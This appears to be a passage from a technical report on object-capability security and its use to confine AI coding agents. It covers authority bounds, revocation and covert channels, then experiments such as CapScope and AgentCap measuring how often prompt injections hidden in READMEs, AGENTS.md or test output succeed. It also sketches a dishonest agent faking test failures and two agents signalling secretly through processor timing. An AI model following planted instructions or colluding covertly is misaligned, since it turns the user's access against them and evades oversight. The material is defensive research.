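| Current permissions (CP) | References that objects hold now | Trivial | No |
| Eventual permissions (EP) | References that objects will ever hold | Intractable | No |
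| Behaviour-based bound on permission (BP) | References that could arise, given how the relied-upon objects behave | Takes work | No |
| Topology-based bound on permission (TP) | References that could arise if every object did everything it could | Easy | No |
| Eventual authority (EA) | Access that objects will ever have, direct or indirect | Intractable | Yes |
| Behaviour-based bound on authority (BA) | Access that could arise, given how the relied-upon objects behave | Takes work | Yes |
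| Topology-based bound on authority (TA) | Access that could arise if every object did everything it could | Easy | Yes |

Miller calls a set safe if, whenever a pair of objects is missing from it, the first object will never affect the second. The four permission sets are not safe in this sense because they leave out indirect access.

The two eventual sets are intractable because they depend on what programs will do. Suppose the Orchestrator's code searches for an odd perfect number and sends the Patcher the Test tool when it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the Patcher will get the tool. A bound avoids the problem by including every pair that might occur:

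```
CP ⊆ EP ⊆ BP ⊆ TP
EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA
EP ⊆ EA,   BP ⊆ BA,   TP ⊆ TA
```

The auditor can rule out an access if its pair is missing from a bound, because the pair is then also missing from the smaller set that the auditor can't compute. If the pair is present, the access might arise, but the bound can't confirm it. Miller and Shapiro describe this as a reliable "no" or "maybe".

Miller recommends BA, the smallest of the sets that are both safe and feasible to compute. TA is also safe, but an auditor who uses it will reject many acceptable designs. These terms vary slightly between authors. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* adds the term "current authority" and uses "authority" only for access without a direct reference, whereas Miller also uses it for access through a direct reference.

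### When a computer can work out the bound

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system in its model, whether a given right can leak. The model uses tables of permissions like Lampson's. A system's designer chooses a list of commands, each of which checks that certain rights are in certain cells of the table, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. Auditors sometimes hear that it is impossible to work out who could come to reach what, and that claim goes back to this proof.

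Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

1. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the table, and each row has an "own" right over the next one.
2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the row has over itself. So does the machine's state, but only in the row for the square that the machine is reading.
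3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command, which deletes the old symbol and state and adds the new ones.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever reaches its final state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary right leaks. Harrison and colleagues add that this holds even for some fixed lists of commands. The question becomes decidable if commands can't create new rows or columns, but the test would probably take exponential time.

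They did find an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. It isn't much use, because creating a file and recording its owner already takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li later found that a proof about the difficulty of this restricted problem relied on the faulty assumption that an analyst could ignore the deletion of rights, and they supplied a corrected proof.

Harrison and colleagues pointed out that an algorithm may still exist for a particular system. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in the same year. In their system, now known as the take-grant model, the time to answer the question grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

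The take-grant model has a few fixed rules. A program with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a program with a "grant" right over another can give it any right it holds itself. Programs can also create objects and give up rights. If every point in the graph is an active program, one program can come to share another's right whenever a chain of take and grant arrows joins them, whichever way the arrows point. A single search of the graph will find such a chain.

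This is nearly the colouring proof turned into an algorithm. Introduction resembles granting. Asking an object for a reference resembles taking, if the auditor assumes the object always agrees. Miller and Shapiro say that people often misread the 1976 result as covering every system. They write that it instead shows that designing undecidable rules is "depressingly easy".

### The procedure

An audit of an object-capability system has five steps:

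1. List every reference that each object holds at a chosen starting moment, including any that the platform supplies.
2. Draw the graph.
3. Choose the relied-upon objects, and write down exactly what the audit assumes about each one.
4. Compute the bound.
5. Read the code of the relied-upon objects to check the assumptions.

For step 4, the auditor repeatedly adds arrows to the graph. If an object outside the relied-upon group holds references to Y and Z, it might introduce them, so the auditor adds an arrow from Y to Z. The object might also send Y a reference to the object itself, which would add an arrow from Y to the object. For a relied-upon object, the auditor adds only the arrows permitted by the assumption about that object. Every call gives the receiver a way to answer, so a call also counts as an arrow from the receiver to the caller. Objects created later count as part of their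 creators. The process must end, because seven objects can have at most 7 × 6 = 42 arrows between them.

Harrison and colleagues recommended a simpler version of step 3, in which someone checking whether a right is safe to grant first deletes the "reliable" subjects from the table. Otherwise the test will report that the owner of a file could give it away. Deleting an object amounts to assuming that it never passes anything on. Auditors often need a more specific assumption, for instance that an object passes on one reference but not another.

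Software can help with such assumptions. Miller describes SCOLL, a tool by Fred Spiessens, Yves Jaradin and Peter Van Roy that extends the take-grant approach to compute bounds on authority based on how programs behave. It has analysed several small programs designed to restrict access.

### Nine pairs in the bug-fixing example

In the bug-fixing example, the Host holds the Test tool, the Writer and the Mailer. To audit the permissions, we work out whether each of the Orchestrator, the Runner and the Patcher could come to hold each of these three tools, so there are nine pairs to check.

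| What the audit assumes | Orchestrator | Runner | Patcher | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (References held now) | Test tool, Writer | Test tool | Writer | 4 |
| Nothing about any object | All three | All three | All three | 9 |
| The Host never passes on the Mailer | Test tool, Writer | Test tool, Writer | Test tool, Writer | 6 |
| Also, the Orchestrator passes nothing on and the tools store no references | Test tool, Writer | Test tool | Writer | 4 |

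The second row has all nine pairs because the whole system is connected. For example, the Host could send the Mailer to the Orchestrator, which could send it on to both helpers.

In the third row, the Host must not send anyone a reference to the Mailer, or send the Mailer a reference to any other object. If the Host gave the Mailer a reference to the Orchestrator, perhaps so that the Mailer could report failed deliveries, the Mailer's code could send the Orchestrator a reference to the Mailer.

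The fourth row assumes that the tools don't store references. If the Test tool can store them, the Runner can leave a reference to itself there, and the Host can pick it up the next time it calls the tool. The Host can then send the Runner a reference to the Writer without breaking its rule, which covers only the Mailer. The auditor can close this gap by checking either that the tools store nothing or that the Host passes nothing on once it has set up the system. The better check is probably whichever requires reading less code.

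The first and last rows have the same four pairs, but the first describes one moment, while the last covers the whole life of the system, provided the assumptions are true. To check those assumptions, the auditor has to read the Host, the Orchestrator and the tools, but not the Runner or the Patcher. A stranger could therefore write the Runner and the Patcher, and the owner could replace them every night without repeating the audit.

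The assumptions also restrict what the system can do. If the Patcher has to check its own edits, the Orchestrator must send it the Test tool, and the last count rises to five.

### How a read-only registry changes the counts

Now suppose the platform includes a global registry where any program can look up a service by name. A reviewer might approve it because it is read-only, so programs can't use it to leave messages or references for each other. But any program can get the Mailer from one of its entries.

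| What the audit assumes | Without the registry | With the registry |
|---|---|---|
| (References held now) | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing about any object | 9 | 9 |
| The Host never passes on the Mailer | 6 | 9 |
| Also, the Orchestrator passes nothing on and the tools store no references | 4 | 7 |

The Host still doesn't share the Mailer, but this no longer restricts access, because all three programs can look it up. That adds three pairs to each of the last two rows. The list of current permissions doesn't change, since no program has looked up the Mailer yet.

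The assumption that tools store nothing also matters more now. Every program can reach the Mailer, so if the Mailer stored references, the Patcher could leave a reference to the Writer there for the Runner to collect. The last count would then be nine instead of seven. The same would happen if programs could store references in the registry.

Removing the Mailer's entry would fix the problem, as would giving the registry only to the programs that need it. An auditor who noted only that the registry is read-only would have missed the problem.

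### What the Runner can do without the Writer

So far the audit has counted only references, so even its strictest count is a bound on permission, which Miller classes as unsafe. The Runner, which reports test results to the Orchestrator, could report a failure that never happened and recommend replacing a line in the project's payment code. If the Orchestrator acts on the report by telling the Patcher to make the change, the Runner has caused a file to change without ever holding a reference to the Writer.

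How much the Runner can do depends on what the Orchestrator does with the report, even though the permission count is four in both of the following cases. Suppose the Orchestrator reads only whether the tests passed, and restores the previous version if they failed. A dishonest Runner can undo good work, but can't write text of its own into any file. If the Orchestrator instead forwards the Runner's recommendation to the Patcher as text, the Runner can write almost anything the Patcher can.

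The Mailer has the same problem. If the Host emails the Orchestrator's final report to the project's owner, the Orchestrator controls the email's text, and the helpers can influence it through the Orchestrator. None of them can choose the recipient unless the Host takes the address from the report. All nine pairs are possible again as indirect access, although the direct references are still limited to four.

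So the auditor has to read the relied-upon code twice, once for the references it sends and once for what it does with the data it receives. The second reading is usually harder. If the Orchestrator is an AI agent that reads reports as ordinary text, there may be no code that limits how the reports affect it.

### Caretakers, membranes and taking access back

The Orchestrator may want to let the Patcher use the Writer today but not tomorrow. It can't take back a reference, so it gives the Patcher a caretaker instead. Miller traces the pattern to a 1974 design by Redell. Here is a JavaScript version for a tool that is a single function:

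```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  const caretaker = harden((...args) => {
    if (!enabled) throw Error("disabled");
    return target(...args);
  });
  const gate = harden({ disable() { enabled = false; } });
  return [caretaker, gate];
}
```

The Orchestrator sends the Patcher `caretaker` and keeps `gate`. When the Orchestrator calls `gate.disable()`, the Patcher still has its reference, but it no longer does anything. Miller and colleagues point out that this also cuts off anyone the Patcher shared its access with, since the Patcher could share only the caretaker.

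Caretakers can make a list of current permissions show a loss of access that hasn't happened, or fail to show a real one. With the caretaker in place, the Patcher no longer holds the Writer, so the count for the nine pairs drops from four to three, but the Patcher can edit files as before. When the Orchestrator disables the caretaker, the Patcher loses that access, but the list doesn't change. Miller applies this to a 1984 proposal by Karger and Herbert, which would have given a security officer a list of everyone permitted to access a resource. Users who followed good practice by giving out limited access through intermediaries would have made the officer's list less accurate.

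A topology-based bound has the opposite fault. The caretaker holds the Writer, so the bound includes the possibility that the caretaker will pass the Writer to the Patcher. The code above never does this, provided the Writer never returns anything that leads back to itself.

That condition about the Writer is a real weakness of the simple caretaker. If the Writer returns a reference to the folder it has just changed, the caretaker passes the reference straight to the Patcher, which can go on using the folder after the Orchestrator calls `disable`. A membrane deals with this by wrapping every reference that crosses it in either direction:

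```js
function makeMembrane(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  const wrap = x => {
    if (isData(x)) return x;
    return harden((...args) => {
      if (!enabled) throw Error("disabled");
      return wrap(x(...args.map(wrap)));
    });
  };
  const gate = harden({ disable() { enabled = false; } });
  return [wrap(target), gate];
}
```

The folder now reaches the Patcher in a wrapper of its own, which the same gate controls. The membrane wraps arguments as well as results because the two sides might cooperate. The Patcher could pass the Writer a function, and the Writer could call it with a direct reference to itself. Since the membrane has wrapped that function too, the Writer's reference arrives wrapped. (A complete version would also need to handle exceptions, which can carry references in JavaScript, and objects with several methods.)

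Data crosses a membrane unwrapped. If the Patcher has already read a password, `disable` won't make it forget.

Revocation is less certain between machines. Suppose Alice gives Bob access to Carol, and all three are on different computers. Miller says that Alice can run the caretaker on her own machine, where she can always switch it off, but then all of Bob's messages to Carol have to travel through Alice's machine. If she runs it on Carol's machine instead, a broken connection could stop her message to disable it, and Bob would keep his access. Miller proposes a gate that disables itself when it loses contact with Alice for longer than a set time. This limits how long Bob can keep unwanted access, but an ordinary network fault that lasts longer than the set time will also cut him off until Alice reconnects and re-enables the gate.

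### A one-way channel

Another early argument against capabilities shows what an auditor loses by ignoring the code of relied-upon objects. Military systems often require that a program cleared for secret material can send information to one cleared for top secret material, but not the other way round. In 1984 Earl Boebert described an attack on a capability system meant to enforce this rule. The secret program stores its capability for writing to the secret area in that same area. The top secret program, which is allowed to read the area, reads the capability and uses it to write top secret information there.

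For years, other researchers cited the attack as proof that capabilities can't enforce such a rule. Miller and colleagues reply that it works only if a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. Miller's own solution is a short program between the two levels, here in JavaScript:

```js
let value = 0;
const writeUp = harden(n => {
  if (!Number.isInteger(n)) throw Error("integers only");
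  value = n;
});
const readDown = harden(() => value);
```

The secret program gets `writeUp` and the top secret program gets `readDown`. The code connecting them lets through only integers, and only upwards, from secret to top secret. An auditor who looked only at the topology would have to assume, as Boebert did, that a capability could also pass through.

This kind of audit works only on a platform that keeps references and data apart. It does not work between machines on the open internet, because a secret integer can serve as a reference there.

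### The objection that nobody knows who has access

Someone who receives a capability can pass it on, and the original owner may never find out. A manager accustomed to access control lists may find this unacceptable, because a list at least names the people allowed in. Habitat Chronicles concedes that with capabilities there is no way to know who has access.

Its first reply is that access control lists don't show the manager who has access either, since they record only whom to hold responsible. People who need to share access but have no approved way to do it will share passwords, and in the writer's experience almost every assistant knows the boss's password. The assistant then gets everything the password protects, perhaps including personnel files and the company's bank account, and the logs attribute the assistant's actions to the boss. The same happens on a smaller scale whenever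 someone runs a program for a colleague.

This shows only that both approaches have the weakness. The essay's second reply is that the boss can give the assistant an intermediary that reaches only the calendar and records who received it, why, and each time it is used. If something goes wrong, the boss knows whose access was involved and can switch off that intermediary alone.

In 2007 Miller, Jed Donnelley and Alan Karp described a protocol named Horton that does this systematically. If Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, her request leads Carol's side to create a separate access point that only Bob can pick up. Carol then knows that Alice introduced Bob, can attribute his requests to him, and can cut him off without affecting Alice.

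Bob can still forward requests for a friend, and Carol's log will record them as Bob's. That seems fair, since Bob chose to forward them. The log therefore shows who is responsible for each request, but it may not show everyone who benefits. No access control system can identify all of them if its users are free to talk to each other.

An auditor can often manage without a record of who has access now. A bound on who could ever gain access doesn't show who has the Mailer today, but it can show that the Patcher will never get it, however many times other programs pass references on. For an important resource, this is probably more useful to know.

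### Audits of real systems

CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small embedded devices, automates the first two steps of the procedure. A builder combines all of a device's software into one file, divided into compartments. The tool that assembles the file also writes a report listing, for each compartment, the functions it may call in other compartments and the hardware it may use. An auditor can write rules and have a program check the report against them. A rule might require that only the network driver can use the network hardware.

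This suits a device whose software rarely changes after it leaves the factory, because the report can cover every compartment. But the report describes only what each compartment starts with. While the device is running, one compartment can pass another a pointer in a call, and the report won't show it. To account for pointers passed this way, the auditor still has to choose which compartments to rely on and read their code.

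An auditor can answer some questions about a Joe-E method by reading only its first line, which lists the types of its arguments. Joe-E has no changeable global variables, so if the arguments and the object the method belongs to are all immutable, the method can't change anything outside itself or draw on hidden information. It will therefore always give the same result for the same input. In 2008 Finifter, Mettler, Sastry and Wagner rewrote an encryption library, an experimental voting machine and an HTML parser so that their main methods had this property.

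For the encryption library, this means a program can encrypt a file, decrypt it immediately and compare the result with the original. If they match, the same decryption will work next year, because it can't depend on the date or anything else that might have changed.

People have also applied this kind of analysis to systems that weren't designed for it. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* extended the take-grant model, used it to look for security weaknesses in an existing computer system, and worked out how to repair them. It concluded that the model is usable for such systems only with the extensions.

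### What the bound leaves out

The tools in the bug-fixing example act on things that aren't in the reference graph, and one object can affect another through those things. The Patcher can write a file that looks like a test, and the next time the Runner calls the Test tool, the tool will run the Patcher's code. If the Test tool is an ordinary Unix process, that code can open any file the user can open, and can send email without the Mailer. None of the counts above includes this. To catch it, the auditor has to treat the disk as an object that the Writer changes and the Test tool reads, and find out what the Test tool's process is allowed to do. The best fix is probably to run the tests in a process that can't access the network or any files outside the project.

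Miller's bounds also leave out covert channels, such as the signals the confined calculator could send through its memory use. Suppose the same dishonest author wrote the Runner and the Patcher, and both run on the same machine. The Runner keeps the processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and leaves it idle for one second to signal a 0, and the Patcher reads the signal by measuring how fast its own code runs. At one bit per second, sending 40 eight-bit characters takes 320 seconds, a little over five minutes. The Patcher can then write those characters to a file.

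Neither program has gained a reference, so the permission count of four is still correct. The bound on authority is wrong, because the Runner has chosen the contents of a file even if the Orchestrator ignores everything the Runner reports. An auditor worried about this can ask the builder to withhold clocks from both programs or run them on separate machines. Both measures make the signal harder to send, but the Runner can still vary how long each test run takes, and the Patcher may be able to detect this from when its next job arrives.

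## Applying the rule to AI agents and their tools

An AI agent built around a language model acts by producing text. When the Patcher in the bug-fixing example wants to change a file, its model writes something like this:

```json
{"tool": "write", "path": "src/fees.py", "content": "..."}
```

When a model asks to change a file, the host, an ordinary program that runs the model and carries out its requests, opens the file and makes the change. The host usually has all of the user's permissions, so it can open any path the model writes, just as `cp` can on Unix. The model can't hold an unforgeable reference itself, because it can write any string, including strings it has never seen.

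This makes it easy to turn the agent into a confused deputy. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a document or a program's output, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The agent then uses the power supplied by its host on a target chosen by the attacker. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) cites a study in which such attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against production coding editors.

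A model that produces text can still use capabilities. The host can keep a table of references for each agent, as seL4's kernel does for each program, and let the model refer to an entry by writing "handle 3". *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a host component that works this way. Alternatively, the host can let the model write paths, then check each one itself against a list of what that agent may use.

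Handles have a small advantage over paths, because an attacker who edits a README can name a path but doesn't know what this agent's handle 3 refers to. The attacker can still write "replace the signing key", and the model may look through its handles for the right one. Handles limit the targets that a deceived agent can reach, but it can still choose badly among them.

For an audit, the model, its conversation and its table count as one object, since anything in the conversation can affect the next request. Two sub-agents that share a list of tools and a login also count as one object, and they are separate only if the host keeps a separate table for each.

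### How an agent comes to hold a tool or a file

| Event | Route | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The host starts the agent with tools, files and logins | Endowment | Whoever configured the host |
| The agent starts a sub-agent | Parenthood | The agent |
| The sub-agent starts with some of the agent's tools | Endowment | The agent, within the host's limits |
| A tool or another agent sends a handle during the task | Introduction | The sender |
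| The user picks a file for the agent | Introduction | The user |

The first row often includes more than the builder meant to grant. A program that the host starts normally inherits the host's environment variables, which may contain passwords, and it can use any login that the user's command-line tools have saved.

The last row has a name among capability programmers. A powerbox is a component that holds references to many of the user's things and passes on only the ones the user picks. The "open file" dialog that gives a word processor one open document is a powerbox. An agent could use one like this:

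1. The agent asks for somewhere to save its report, without naming a file.
2. The powerbox, which belongs to the host, shows the user their folders.
3. The user picks a file.
4. The powerbox puts a reference to that file in the agent's table.

Many agents instead show a prompt such as "Allow write to src/auth/keys.py?" The agent has chosen the target, and the user has to judge whether that choice makes sense. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people get tired of these prompts and tend to ignore them. In a powerbox, the user's choice both names the file and permits its use, so the user has no separate security question to answer. But a powerbox is less useful for a coding task in which the agent needs dozens of files that the user couldn't list in advance. The user would probably pick the whole project folder, which grants broad access.

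The approval has to reach the host by a channel that the model can't write to. PORTICO, for example, ignores any claim in the model's text that the user has approved something. The approval also has to come before the action. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that broke this condition. One let a project's code run before the user accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. The other let a malicious project send out data, including the user's API keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted it. Anthropic has patched both.

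Designers disagree about what an approval should do. In CapScope, Bouras and colleagues' system, an approval adds a new capability. In the runtime that *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes, approval is an extra condition and can't make up for a missing capability. Zhang's rule protects a user who clicks "yes" too quickly, but someone then has to grant the capability separately when the agent needs it.

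### CapScope's three rules

CapScope adds permission checks to Pi, an open-source coding agent. Its test setup is almost the same as the one in the bug-fixing example. An orchestrator plans a repair, a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier runs the tests again.

A capability in CapScope combines a type of effect (read, write or execute) with a test for the arguments. For reading and writing, the host resolves `..` and symbolic links, then checks that the path is a given file or lies inside a given folder. For execution, it checks that the command begins with an allowed sequence of words. The host splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission to run `pytest`, a common Python test program, doesn't cover `pytest && curl`. The host keeps a separate store of capabilities for each agent, and the models can't read or change these stores.

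Three rules govern the stores:

```
Mint:    ceiling = policy(user's request, names of the project's files)

Derive:  new store = every requested capability that fits inside
                     a capability the delegating agent may pass on

Invoke:  run a tool only if the calling agent's store has a capability
         with the right effect type that accepts these arguments
```

Mint runs before any agent reads a file's contents. A separate call to a language model receives the user's request and the file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a list of capabilities, called the ceiling, which stays fixed unless the user approves an addition. The same step fills the orchestrator's own store, which may contain less than the ceiling.

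Derive applies when an agent starts a sub-agent. The parent's model proposes what the sub-agent should get, and the host may add what the role normally needs. The host then drops anything the parent may not pass on. The orchestrator may pass on anything in the ceiling, while any other agent may pass on only what is in its own store. A grant can shrink, for example from `src/` to `src/parser.py`, but it can't grow.

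It follows that every action the host carries out traces back to a trusted grant:

1. Only Invoke runs a tool, and it requires a matching capability in the caller's store.
2. If the caller is the orchestrator, that capability came from the ceiling.
3. If the caller is a sub-agent, Derive put the capability there, so it fits inside one that the parent was allowed to pass on.
4. Following the parents back leads, after a finite number of steps, to the ceiling.
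5. Only Mint adds anything to the ceiling.

Like the colouring proof, this argument uses induction, but it sets an upper limit on each agent's grants rather than showing that unconnected parts stay separate. It assumes that every action goes through the host, that the host checks paths and commands correctly, and that no file name contains an injection.

Mint and Derive are both forms of endowment. CapScope can give a running agent a new capability only through user approval. If the patcher turned out to need the test command halfway through, the orchestrator would have to start another sub-agent.

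CapScope also breaks the rule that an object can pass on only references it holds, because an orchestrator that can only read files may give a patcher permission to write to them. An auditor should still count the orchestrator as able to change files, because it can create the patcher and tell it what to write.

Bouras and colleagues say CapScope is a reference monitor, a component that checks every request before it takes effect. They say it isn't an object-capability system because the model still names files with strings, and the host looks up whether that agent may use the name.

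### What happened in 300 runs

The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. In each run, the researchers hid the same instruction in one of five places: the README, a file of agent instructions named AGENTS.md, a "skill" file with reusable instructions, a comment in the code, or the output of the tests. They compared four kinds of permission and ran every combination three times, which gives 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs. All runs used the same model, Qwen3.5-Flash.

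The hidden instruction was to run a program in the project or write to one of its files. Either action could be reasonable in another task, but the repair required neither. Each injected action left a marker on the disk if it ran, so the researchers could check for the marker instead of relying on the agent's account.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
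| All of the user's powers | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list covered familiar dangers such as `sudo`, `rm -rf` and password files, but it barely helped because the injected actions looked like ordinary work.

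The third row is the most useful comparison because its policy also came from the user's request before any agent had read the injection. But a shared policy has to allow everything that any of the agents needs. Suppose the test output, which the runner reads, contains a fake notice with instructions to replace the signing key in `src/auth/keys.py`. A shared policy would let the runner write in `src/` because the patcher needs to, whereas CapScope gives the runner no right to write.

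The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. The repeated attempts account for some of the extra time. Five runs also reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the average. The median was 208 seconds.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two of them, Mint left out permission to write to the file that contained the bug. In two more, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the orchestrator never passed the job to a patcher. In the other three, the tests passed, but the run had gone over its time limit.

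All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, where 11 of 15 attacks had succeeded under the shared policy. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations but don't say how many of the three attacks each one covers. A sub-agent sometimes received more than its job required, such as a whole folder when it needed one file. The injected text also sometimes influenced the orchestrator's description of the job, so the orchestrator or the host's own additions gave the sub-agent exactly what the attacker wanted. Both kinds of grant were within the ceiling, so all three rules worked as written.

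Under the second explanation, the orchestrator is the weak point in the design. It decides who gets what, so an auditor would want to treat it as a relied-upon object, but it is a language model that reads files an attacker can edit. The README and the skill file also usually reach the orchestrator first, yet none of the 30 attacks through them worked. AGENTS.md may be more dangerous because the agent loads it automatically. The numbers are too small to be sure, since even if all three files were equally dangerous, three successes would all involve the same file about one time in ten.

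The results are good evidence that separate permissions for each agent stop attacks that need a permission the deceived agent doesn't have. They don't cover an attacker asking the patcher to put a backdoor in the file it is repairing. The experiment also used only one model and short tasks, and a long task would give Mint more chances to grant too much or too little.

### References as variables in a program

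An agent can get closer to a real object-capability system if its model writes programs instead of tool calls. Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, in which the model writes Scala 3 code that a compiler checks before it runs. References are ordinary variables in this code. Scala's type system tracks them, so a function's type records which capabilities the function can use.

This allows a kind of restriction that a list of permitted tools can't express. TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities at all:

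```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.length)         // accepted
secret.map(s => output.write(s))  // rejected by the compiler
```

The agent may be allowed to read the key and to write to `output`, but it can't write code that writes the key to `output`. If the agent prints the secret, the user sees it on their screen, but the model receives only a row of asterisks. The agent can have a second, trusted model summarize the secret, and the summary comes back in the same wrapper.

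The type system can also limit how long a reference lasts. The agent gets access to a folder only inside a marked block of code, and the compiler rejects any code that would carry the reference out of the block.

To make this work, the researchers had to forbid several Scala features in the agent's code, including reflection and unchecked type casts. They also allowed global capabilities, which the usual object-capability rules forbid. A builder can put a document database in a global variable, and any of the agent's code can name it. Odersky and colleagues consider this safe because a function's type shows whether it uses the database. That is enough to keep the database away from a particular function, but not to isolate two parts of the agent's code from each other. An auditor should therefore draw an arrow to each global capability from all the code that can name it.

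The researchers tested TACIT on a project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to get the secrets directly, for a total of 131 trials. They ran these with two models, with and without the wrapper. With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. The difference was largest for the 11 direct requests, where MiniMax gave away secrets in 8 when it ran without the wrapper.

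The perfect score is not very surprising, because the researchers designed these trials around the property that the compiler enforces. They also adapted AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, and one injection got through in those tests. Perhaps more surprisingly, the restrictions did little harm to performance. On simulated customer service tasks, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better when they wrote Scala than when they used ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax did slightly worse with Scala, solving 41.7% instead of 43.3%.

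Odersky and others had already published computer-checked proofs about the underlying type system. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted version of Scala the agents use still needs its own proof.

### A signed token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts the permission in a signed token. For each tool call, the model submits a request that specifies the tool, the arguments and the purpose. A policy engine checks the request and issues a token, which might, for example, allow one bank transfer within the next 30 seconds. A gateway then checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

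The stated purpose is weak evidence, since a deceived model can state any purpose. It is more useful to check where a tool call's arguments came from. For example, the policy can mark the recipient of a payment as sensitive. The engine then refuses the payment if the recipient's name came only from an email the agent read, but can allow it if the user also mentioned that recipient. This addresses the confused deputy problem directly, because the engine checks who chose the recipient as well as whether the agent may make payments.

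An agent can pass its permission only to a sub-agent in the same session, and the host compares the two tokens:

```
action and resource:     child = parent
number of calls:         child ≤ parent
expiry time:             child ≤ parent
further delegations:     child < parent
```

The last line limits the length of every delegation chain. If the first token allows three further delegations, the next allows at most two, then one, then none.

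Policies can also forbid combinations of capabilities, such as access to private data together with a way to send messages out. A system that checks each capability alone would approve these combinations. For a customer service policy with eight capabilities, AgentCap's analysis tool checked all 28 pairs before anyone ran an agent, and found no permitted pair that combined private data access with a way to send messages out. It also found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because two of the policy's rules contradicted each other.

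AgentCap reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's 949 attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a second set of attacks, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Task completion under attack hardly changed on AgentDojo, but on InjecAgent it fell by about 12 percentage points with GPT-4o and 8 with GPT-5.4.

The remaining attacks succeeded for three reasons. Some only required the agent to say something, which no check on tools can prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't mark as sensitive, or inserted text through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The last two are mistakes in the policy, and a real deployment might have more of them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had the descriptions of the test tasks when they wrote their AgentDojo policies, but the owner of a deployed agent can't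 read its future tasks in advance. They also ran each test only once.

### New tools without new permissions, and labels on data

Some agents write their own tools or install new ones while they work. Zhang designed Agent libOS so that new tools don't expand an agent's permissions. The runtime keeps a set of capabilities for each agent and checks it just before a file, network connection or other resource changes. An agent can write a tool that deletes files, but the tool will fail unless the agent already had permission to delete them.

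When an agent creates a new object, the runtime gives it a handle to that object, which is an example of parenthood. Sub-agents get the same permissions as their parent or fewer. In Zhang's tests of the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded, and unauthorized actions and wrongful refusals were each 0 out of 119. Zhang presents these as results for one configuration, not as rates to expect elsewhere.

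CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the word "capabilities" to mean labels on data, which can show, for example, that a piece of text came from an untrusted source. One model plans the work, another reads the untrusted text, and an interpreter checks the labels before it calls a tool. Unlike the capabilities in this report, a label doesn't let a program do anything, so the three routes don't describe how labels spread. Odersky and colleagues, whose own system is a rival to CaMeL, argue that a label is lost once the text enters a model's conversation.

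| Design | Where permissions are | What the model writes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | A store for each agent, in the host | Paths and commands | Whatever an allowed command does |
| PORTICO | A table of handles, in the host | Handles | Tools that bypass the table |
| AgentCap | Signed tokens for one agent and session | Tool names, arguments and a purpose | Arguments the policy doesn't mark |
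| Agent libOS | A set for each agent, in the runtime | Tool calls | Programs that run directly under the user's account |
| TACIT | Variables in checked code | Scala programs | External commands |
| CaMeL | Labels on data, checked by an interpreter | A plan for the interpreter | Text in a model's conversation, according to Odersky and colleagues |

Of the systems in this report, TACIT comes closest to the rule, since its references are values that the agent's code can hold and pass on. The others mostly check a request against a table, which is easier to add to an existing agent and may be the better choice for a builder who wants protection soon.

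### Shell commands and found credentials

A shell command can undo most of these protections, because it starts a program that has its own access to the machine. Builders often respond by listing forbidden commands. Rashidi reports on a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which an automated tool looked for ways around them and tested each workaround it found. Depending on the kind of workaround, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed.

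A list of permitted commands is safer, but each permission allows more than its name suggests. `pytest`, like the Test tool in the bug-fixing example, runs whatever code somebody has put in the project. CapScope has this gap, and TACIT's guarantee no longer holds once the agent starts an external program, so both still need to run such commands in a restricted process.

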